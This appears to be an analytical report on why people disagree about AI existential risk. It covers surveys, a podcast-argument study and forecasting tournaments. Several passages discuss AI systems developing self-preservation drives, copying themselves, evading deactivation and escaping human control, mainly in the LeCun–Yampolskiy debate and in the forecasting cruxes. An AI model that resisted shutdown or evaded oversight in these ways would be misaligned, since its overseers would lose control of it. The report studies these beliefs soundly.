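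Mass unemployment would be a strong argument for restricting AI, so if self-interest shaped their views, staff should be tempted to believe that AI can do most people's work without putting them out of a job. They showed no sign of this. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore trace the disagreement to beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Experience may explain some of the disagreement. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of the public said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

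Anthropic surveyed its own employees, who may have guessed what their employer hoped to hear. Expecting AI to be powerful is also different from expecting it to escape control, so these answers can't show whether staff exaggerate or play down that danger.

### Three accusations of motive

People on every side of AI politics accuse their opponents of choosing their estimates of risk to suit the policies they want. Critics of the industry say companies play down the danger to avoid rules. Others say companies talk up distant catastrophes to get rules that burden smaller rivals and ignore present harms. Opponents of regulation say campaigners exaggerate the danger because they want regulation or donations.

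There is an obvious incentive behind the first accusation, and the public is receptive to it. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that people see a range of reasons why companies promote AI, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers. But distrust is not evidence of deception. It would be better evidence if a company's public statements became more reassuring whenever a bill came up, or contradicted its internal assessments. The staff survey is weak evidence against the accusation, at least on unemployment.

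Those who make the second accusation can point to companies that call for regulation. Anthropic proposes mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models and wants the government to be able to block or recall dangerous ones. A company might propose such tests because it expects to pass them more easily than its competitors, or because it is sincerely worried. The rules would also apply to Anthropic's own models. If anyone has tried to distract the public from present harms, they have not succeeded, since job loss is still the public's most common fear. Anthropic itself published that finding, and also reported that Americans' most popular choice for making AI benefit humanity was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm.

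Polls allow a small check on the third accusation, because campaigners commission them too. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI policy, found that 68% of Americans would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports support from 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. The questions differ, but these results are close to those of pollsters with no such agenda, including Annenberg's 68% for "too little" regulation, so the institute does not seem to have inflated public support. Testing whether campaigners inflate the *risk* would require comparing their public estimates with their private ones, or checking whether they report research that makes the danger look smaller.

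The two accusations against companies are also easily combined into one that can't be tested. If a low risk estimate proves that a company wants to avoid rules and a high one proves that it wants to write them, no estimate could count in its favour. An accuser should say beforehand what an honest company would do differently.

### Opposing a federal AI agency

The 2026 argument over a federal AI agency shows how people can oppose a remedy without denying the risk. Before the midterm elections, researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed voters in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) describes broad agreement between Democrats and Republicans that the federal government should actively regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support,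 poll shows* reports that battleground voters overwhelmingly wanted a new agency and a government-designed safety test for AI models. It predicts that this support will pressure lawmakers to back legislation.

The Examiner reports the industry's objection that such rules could slow development and put the US at a disadvantage to China. In the threshold formula, slower progress is part of the cost of the remedy, *C*. Competition with China also affects *C*, and it may reduce *r*, the share of the risk that the rules would remove, if Chinese developers built the same dangerous systems anyway. Neither point requires a low probability of catastrophe, so a person who put the risk at 20% could make both.

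We can't tell from this what the objectors privately believe. When most voters want safety rules, warning about China is more prudent than calling the danger imaginary, so someone who thought the risk negligible might use the same argument. One could ask the objectors whether they would accept the agency if China adopted equally strict rules. Those who said yes would be objecting to the agency for the reason they gave, while those who said no would have to explain what else they had against it.

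Opposition to a particular law is a poor guide to someone's view of AI risk. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 99 senators voted in the summer of 2025 against a moratorium that would have restricted states' power to regulate AI, and they can hardly all have agreed about how dangerous AI is. In a survey of 1,099 adults in spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 31% supported blocking state AI laws, 40% opposed it and the rest were unsure, while 75% wanted AI to be more regulated. The 31% and the 75% add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents, or at least 19% of those who supported blocking state laws, also wanted more regulation of AI. They may prefer a single national law. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and only 15% wanted the states to do so.

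## Sorting experts' arguments into facts, forecasts, causes and values

Polls seldom record why people believe what they do about AI, so they can't show where two people's reasoning diverges. Long interviews can, because guests who talk for two or three hours have to give reasons. Koçak and colleagues applied their five kinds of premise (current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values) to more than 460 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests since 2018 have included many leading AI researchers, executives and critics. In the September 2026 revision of their study, only about one in nine of the points where disagreements over existential risk begin are about values. The forecasting project that brought together AI sceptics and worried experts reached a similar conclusion.

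### From interview to reasoning chain

Two language models separately break each guest's case into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compares the two versions and settles on a final one. A typical chain has five premises. The models label each premise by kind and record whether the guest stated it.

The models add an unstated premise where the argument needs one. Suppose a guest says that AI will replace truck drivers and concludes that governments should act now. The conclusion follows only if losing these jobs is bad and governments can do something about it, so the models add the first as a value and the second as a causal claim. Adding these premises assumes that guests are trying to be coherent, but not that they are sincere.

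The models then pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. They keep a pair only if no single person could hold both conclusions, and look for the premises that clash. On existential risk, they formed 9,182 pairs and found at least one clash, or divergence, in 7,477 of them.

Some disagreements exist only because of others. Two guests may disagree about whether an AI company is behaving recklessly because they disagree about whether its product is dangerous. If they agreed about the danger, the dispute about recklessness would disappear. Koçak and colleagues call the disagreement about danger a root divergence and the one about recklessness a derivative divergence.

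Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. The later steps are less certain. On existential risk, both models had independently found the same conflict in 74% of cases. In 72.5% of cases, both models' answers matched the final verdict on whether a divergence was a root.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on the podcast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He said engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made jet engines safe over decades. If some AI systems go rogue, he argued, people can use good ones against them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the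 most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a failure.

The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for guardrails to keep up (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent (a cause)
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, applies when the first failure may be fatal (classed as a current fact)

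The other four, including whether better AI is automatically safer AI, depend on the forecast.

Koçak and colleagues judge whether a kind of premise causes more than its share of disagreement by comparing its share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the two chains. LeCun and Yampolskiy used 23 premises between them: 12 current facts, seven causes, three forecasts and one definition. If disagreements were equally likely to start at any premise, forecasts would account for 13% of the roots and current facts for 52%. Each actually accounts for a third, so forecasts divide these two men disproportionately.

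Neither chain contains a value premise, so the comparison could hardly have found a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues comment that both men consider human extinction unacceptable, which is surely right, but the two men may hold AI to different standards of safety. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. Someone who thinks a small risk will always remain but is worth taking could agree with both, and how much risk is worth taking is partly a question of values.

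Yampolskiy and LeCun certainly have a factual disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Between experts with less extreme views, a difference in how much safety they demand could easily be mistaken for a disagreement about engineering.

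The result also depends on how finely the models divide an argument. An earlier version of the study compared the same two interviews and found a single root disagreement, over whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, which it classed as a disagreement about current facts.

### What the disagreements start from

The table gives each kind of premise's average share of the root divergences in three debates, with its base rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

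| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Cause | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Definition | 4.0 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.4 (4.1) |
| Value | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.7) |

The causal disputes about existential risk are largely about whether designers can foresee and control what an AI system will do, or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned. On jobs, guests mostly disagree about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier machines, which destroyed many jobs but created others.

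Values matter most in the debate about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that 80% of its conversations make people feel better immediately. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he values and prefers real human interaction, but he did not dispute any such figure. The models classed all three disagreements between Kuyda and Huberman as differences in values. Better measurements of loneliness would probably not settle this dispute.

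The companionship figure is uncertain. Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so thousands of pairs contain much less information than thousands of separate debates would. Koçak and colleagues account for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the conclusions. On companionship, values exceed their base rate by 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from 9 points below the base rate to 17 above. On existential risk, values fall 5.4 points below their base rate, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 7.9 points, so that shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

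The shortfall on existential risk appears only among the root divergences. Values make up 16.1% of all divergences on the subject, almost exactly their base rate. So guests clash over values about as often as expected, but the models usually classify these clashes as ones that would disappear if the guests agreed about something else. If the models classify clashes this way too often, values matter more than the table suggests.

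Language models may also favour causal explanations. Koçak and colleagues mention earlier research in which models read short descriptions of conflicts and identified the source nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed the conflict to a disagreement about causes. Causes are the largest category in two of the three debates here, and some of the arguments in that category may belong in others.

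### Altman against Dalio

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about jobs in a way that Koçak and colleagues consider rare in their collection. Both expect machines to replace many workers. Altman thinks AI will also improve many jobs, create new ones and make people much richer, and he is not worried about the transition. Dalio agrees that automation is good on average, but says it widens gaps in wealth and opportunity and that governments should treat it as an emergency.

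The models identified four divergences and classified all four as roots. Two are causal disagreements about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without government help. The other two are about values. Altman considers the transition desirable while Dalio considers it harmful, and they also disagree about whether a change that benefits the average person but hurts many others calls for urgent action.

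The value divergences are less well established than the causal ones. Altman approves of people moving from worse jobs to better ones, and Dalio disapproves of inequality and disenfranchisement. They are judging different outcomes, and most people would agree with both judgements. If Altman came to expect what Dalio expects, he might be just as alarmed, in which case the dispute is about causes. Dalio also never stated the two value premises attributed to him, which the models added to complete his argument.

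Dalio gave his interview in 2019, and Altman gave his in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Neither was responding to the other, and Dalio was talking about automation in general. To find out whether they differ in values, someone would have to ask Altman what he would want governments to do if the gains went mostly to the rich.

### Values that leave no gap in an argument

One objection to the study is that people often leave their values unstated, so counting only what guests say aloud would miss them. Koçak and colleagues have a good answer, which is that their method looks for unstated premises and that 42.5% of the value premises in their chains were implicit. But that share depends heavily on the procedure, since an earlier version of the study put it above 90%.

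The reply doesn't help with motivated reasoning, because the models add a value only when the argument would be incomplete without it. A guest might say that AI will be easy to control because engineers always improve their designs, and find this convincing partly because he hates regulation. His argument is complete without that dislike, which is a cause of his belief rather than a premise, so the models would record only a forecast and a causal claim. The argument of a guest who exaggerates the danger because she wants the AI companies stopped would look just as complete.

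Koçak and colleagues say they are describing the arguments people express and make no claim about where the differences come from. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) also warn that people may not know the real reasons for their preferences, as Rethink Priorities did about its survey comments.

So the study is evidence against only one of the two meanings of "really about values". It suggests that most public arguments about existential risk, if both sides spelled them out, would not reduce to a clash of values. It can't show whether values skewed either side's forecasts.

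Even on the weaker meaning, the method probably misses some differences in values, because it discards pairs whose conclusions are compatible. One guest may say that AI companions comfort lonely people, and another that companies can use them to manipulate customers. Both can be right, so the method discards the pair, yet the guests may disagree strongly about whether the comfort is worth the manipulation. Sarewitz described this kind of dispute, in which each side has its facts right but cares about different ones. The models judged only 26% of the opposing pairs on companionship and 37% of those on jobs to be incompatible, compared with 82% on existential risk, where this problem is much smaller.

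The choice of topic matters too. Guests who argue about existential risk are mostly arguing about whether a catastrophe will happen, so they naturally disagree about forecasts and causes. Values probably have more influence on what people want done. The collection contains 157 conclusions about AI regulation and governance, but Koçak and colleagues analysed three other debates in pairs. A natural next step would be to analyse this one the same way.

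A dispute over what counts as good evidence is also hard to place in the five categories. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings of extinction as untestable and said extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The models compared his argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, and found one factual and one causal root of their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the two men disagree partly about what kind of claim is admissible, and that their categories don't separate this from ordinary disagreements about the world.

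The base rate also needs caution because it includes value premises that nobody disputes, such as that extinction is bad. The more of these the models write into the chains, the further values will seem to fall short of it. The plain figure of 11.1% is safer to rely on, though it counts disagreements without measuring their importance. In the threshold formula, for example, a single difference in how bad two people think extinction would be can decide whether they support a halt.

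Finally, one podcast host chose all the guests. Most are well-known researchers and executives, who may prefer technical arguments to moral ones because technical arguments suit the programme or their reputations. A parliamentary debate or a trade union conference might produce a different mix of arguments.

### Tools or agents

Some of the optimists on the podcast described AI as a tool that does only what people direct it to do, while many pessimists described future systems as agents with goals of their own. Field found a similar division when he surveyed 111 AI experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns.

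People who fit the "controllable tool" pattern agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People who fit the "uncontrollable agent" pattern expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

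Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but correlations between answers don't show that experts fall into two camps, because answers would be correlated in the same way if experts were spread evenly between the extremes. Many hold a mixture of views. While 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said the risks are overstated, so at least 20% said both.

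Experts' beliefs also correlated with their policy preferences. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best humans at science and engineering research. On average, experts who wanted AGI built soon rated their agreement that we can always turn AI off at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for those who wanted it never built. As with the polls, the correlation doesn't show which opinion came first.

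Two other results count slightly against an explanation based on values. The statement closest to a question of values was that some AI systems may have a welfare we should care about, and agreement with it had little connection with the other beliefs. The 14 or so industry professionals were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. If dislike of safety work explained their doubts, we would expect them to be the most inclined to call it a waste of time. They might, however, feel differently about a law that delayed their products.

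### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

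People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

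A handful of people could account for much of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The safety researchers' published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Those seven were far more worried than the other respondents. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and the others averaged about 1, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. The result on scalable oversight depends a little less on them. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, but leaving them out would probably raise the 15% only to somewhat over 20%.

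An older survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found little sign of a link between familiarity with AI safety and wanting it to have higher priority. The estimated effect of familiarity was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Even a solid correlation would not show that ignorance causes doubt, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger is absurd. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence.

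If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, explaining the arguments should change minds. Field randomly gave participants one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news article did. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

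A longer introduction had a clearer effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Each respondent estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

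| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates moved most, as expected if unfamiliarity had been holding them down. But if learning the arguments made people permanently more worried, those who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than those who did not, and they didn't. Perhaps the effect fades, or people later hear replies they find convincing. The newcomers may also have been unusual, since people who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably worried already, and the median estimate was around 50% before anyone had spoken.

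The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and the self-selected audience. A stronger study would recruit people who had not sought out the subject and randomly assign them to hear the case for serious risk, the case against it or something unrelated. It would then ask for their estimates again some months later.

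Values could also explain why some people are unfamiliar with the arguments. Someone who expects alignment researchers to recommend regulation may avoid their work, and someone who distrusts AI companies may never read a careful case for optimism. Both could still reason soundly from what they had read. Researchers could test for this by offering people a choice of articles about AI risk and randomly varying which policy each author is said to support.

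## Running an adversarial collaboration on forecasts

Kestin and Soares found that a single evening of argument can change newcomers' estimates. People who already know the arguments are harder to persuade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought such people together in a large tournament, where experts and skilled generalists tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Neither side changed its views much, so in 2023 the institute ran a small adversarial collaboration to find out why.

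### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier short-term forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved others' predictions.

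*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every threat in the tournament, but the difference was much larger for AI.

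Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when a forecast was too distant to be proved wrong soon. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other participants' opinions is stronger evidence. Even if the explanation is right, it need not involve values, since people also look for confirmation of beliefs they would prefer to be false.

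The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Those questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the overall result could hide a difference in accuracy on AI.

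Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, while experts had given 24.6%.

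Those averages favour the experts, but they leave out the advances that did not happen, so someone who gave 90% to every possible advance would score very well, however many false alarms they raised. Being right about the speed of progress also doesn't make someone right about its dangers. A sceptic who underestimated AI's mathematical ability has a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not necessarily to expect it to kill people.

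### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers blamed the lack of agreement on the tournament. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, many had barely encountered the case for AI risk, and few could present it well. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 collaboration to remove these obstacles.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep either the population below one million or the world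 economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants gave an initial estimate and their reasons. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI.
2. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's view, and then they looked together for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.
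3. The organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into precise questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four.
4. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.
5. At the end, participants could revise their original estimates, and a survey asked them for the best arguments on both sides.

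After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. The sceptics' mean, however, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

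Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave complicated answers. Many of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, but people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 have to wait to see who was right.

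Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement.

| Possible explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged properly or did not understand each other | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains only a small part |
| They expected different things in the longer term | Substantial evidence in favour |
| They had different worldviews that go beyond AI | Apparently important, but not studied in detail |

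The evidence on misunderstanding comes mainly from the final survey, in which each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the other group's own account. For example, the sceptics' reasons for doubt and the concerned group's summary of them both included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

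### How much would the answer change your mind?

Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by calculating each one's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, contains an example. A sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3% and gave a 15% chance that AI would play a major part in serious cyberattacks by 2030. Eve would still put the risk at 3% even if this happened, so the question had no value of information for Eve.

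Rosenberg and colleagues also give an invented example of a useful crux. Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. If AI does not show these abilities, her estimate must therefore fall to

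(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

She has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3, so she expects to move by 5.6 points on average.

The project used a logarithmic version of this, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

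*q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux scores about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would score about 0.217, so the crux is worth roughly 2% as much to her. That would still place it among the concerned group's better questions.

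The rule that future estimates must average out to the present one also limits how far a sceptic can expect their forecast to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% contradicts themselves if they also see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. On a call during the project, one sceptic guessed there was a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

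The groups' most valuable questions about the years to 2030 had little in common. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. So each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Participants probably assumed that such people would change their minds only if they had seen strong evidence, so this need not be conformity. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers became less worried.

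Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate based on whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year, the US government required tests before AI systems were deployed, or AI became a partisan issue.

### Would the answer bring people together?

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. A negative value means they should expect it to grow.

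The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The table shows what the answer would mean for Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Their result was the median among all 121 such pairs.

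| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The calculation combines these into a single probability of about 22%, so the expected gap is

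0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. On the project's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, the source of the report's headline figure of about 5%.

Most of the expected agreement would come from testers finding no such abilities by the end of 2030, in which case Yael will become less worried and Blake will stay about as worried as before. If testers do find them, the gap between Yael and Blake will widen, because Yael will react much more strongly. The median sceptic would react more than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance.

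The two participants should also expect different changes in the gap, because they assign the discovery different probabilities. Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of the discovery, so Blake should expect the gap to shrink by 1.8 points. Yael should expect hardly any change, because it is inconsistent for anyone to expect their own estimate to fall on average. If both had given the discovery the same probability, neither could have expected the gap to shrink, so a crux can be expected to narrow a gap only if people disagree about how it will turn out.

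That explains why the same question is much more useful to another pair. Flint, a sceptic, gave the discovery a 1% chance, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. The 5% figure therefore describes only a typical pair. It is also for single questions. Several surprises together might move people much further, but the project did not ask about combinations.

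The alignment researchers' opinions, by contrast, were expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Riley's estimate of the risk would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became much less worried, and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley would most likely end up further from Claire.

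### The first answer

A crux about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. The first cruxes to resolve will therefore all resolve yes. One already appears to have done so. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A proof found with AI settled that hypothesis in November 2026, though the project's rules also require a panel to agree that AI identified the key pieces of the solution.

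The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast. But the result should do almost nothing to settle their dispute, even though both groups considered it unlikely. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not, so the result may even make them slightly less worried.

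Judging either group by this one question would be a mistake. The question about dangerous abilities, which mattered most for narrowing the disagreement, can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

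Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the human population falling by more than half, and people typically rating their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes such an outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

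The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over this longer period, the two groups look much more alike than the 20% and 0.12% figures suggest.

The two groups may still be worried about different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's largest fear was that AI would deliberately cause extinction, which it put at 12% and the sceptics put at 0.02%. The sceptics' largest fear was that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. They put this at 4%, and the concerned group put it at 2%. The survey did not separate these outcomes after 2100. As in the debate between Tegmark and Ball, a broader definition of disaster narrows the gap partly by counting the two sides' different fears together.

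Timing also affects what people should do. Someone could take a disaster in 2700 very seriously and still see no need for a halt today, because there would be centuries to prepare. That judgment depends partly on values, such as how much it matters that the victims would live so far in the future, and partly on tractability, meaning whether people could use the time to make AI safe.

Even when the groups disagreed about how likely a measurable event was, participants could also disagree about what it would mean for AI risk. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some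 saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Worldviews, motives and values

Many of the remaining differences went beyond AI. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out after humans arrived.

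One concerned participant, Teshi, explained that the two sides were making the same kind of calculation from opposite starting points. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk of extinction is about 97%. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the two sides disagree about whether survival or extinction is the default outcome.

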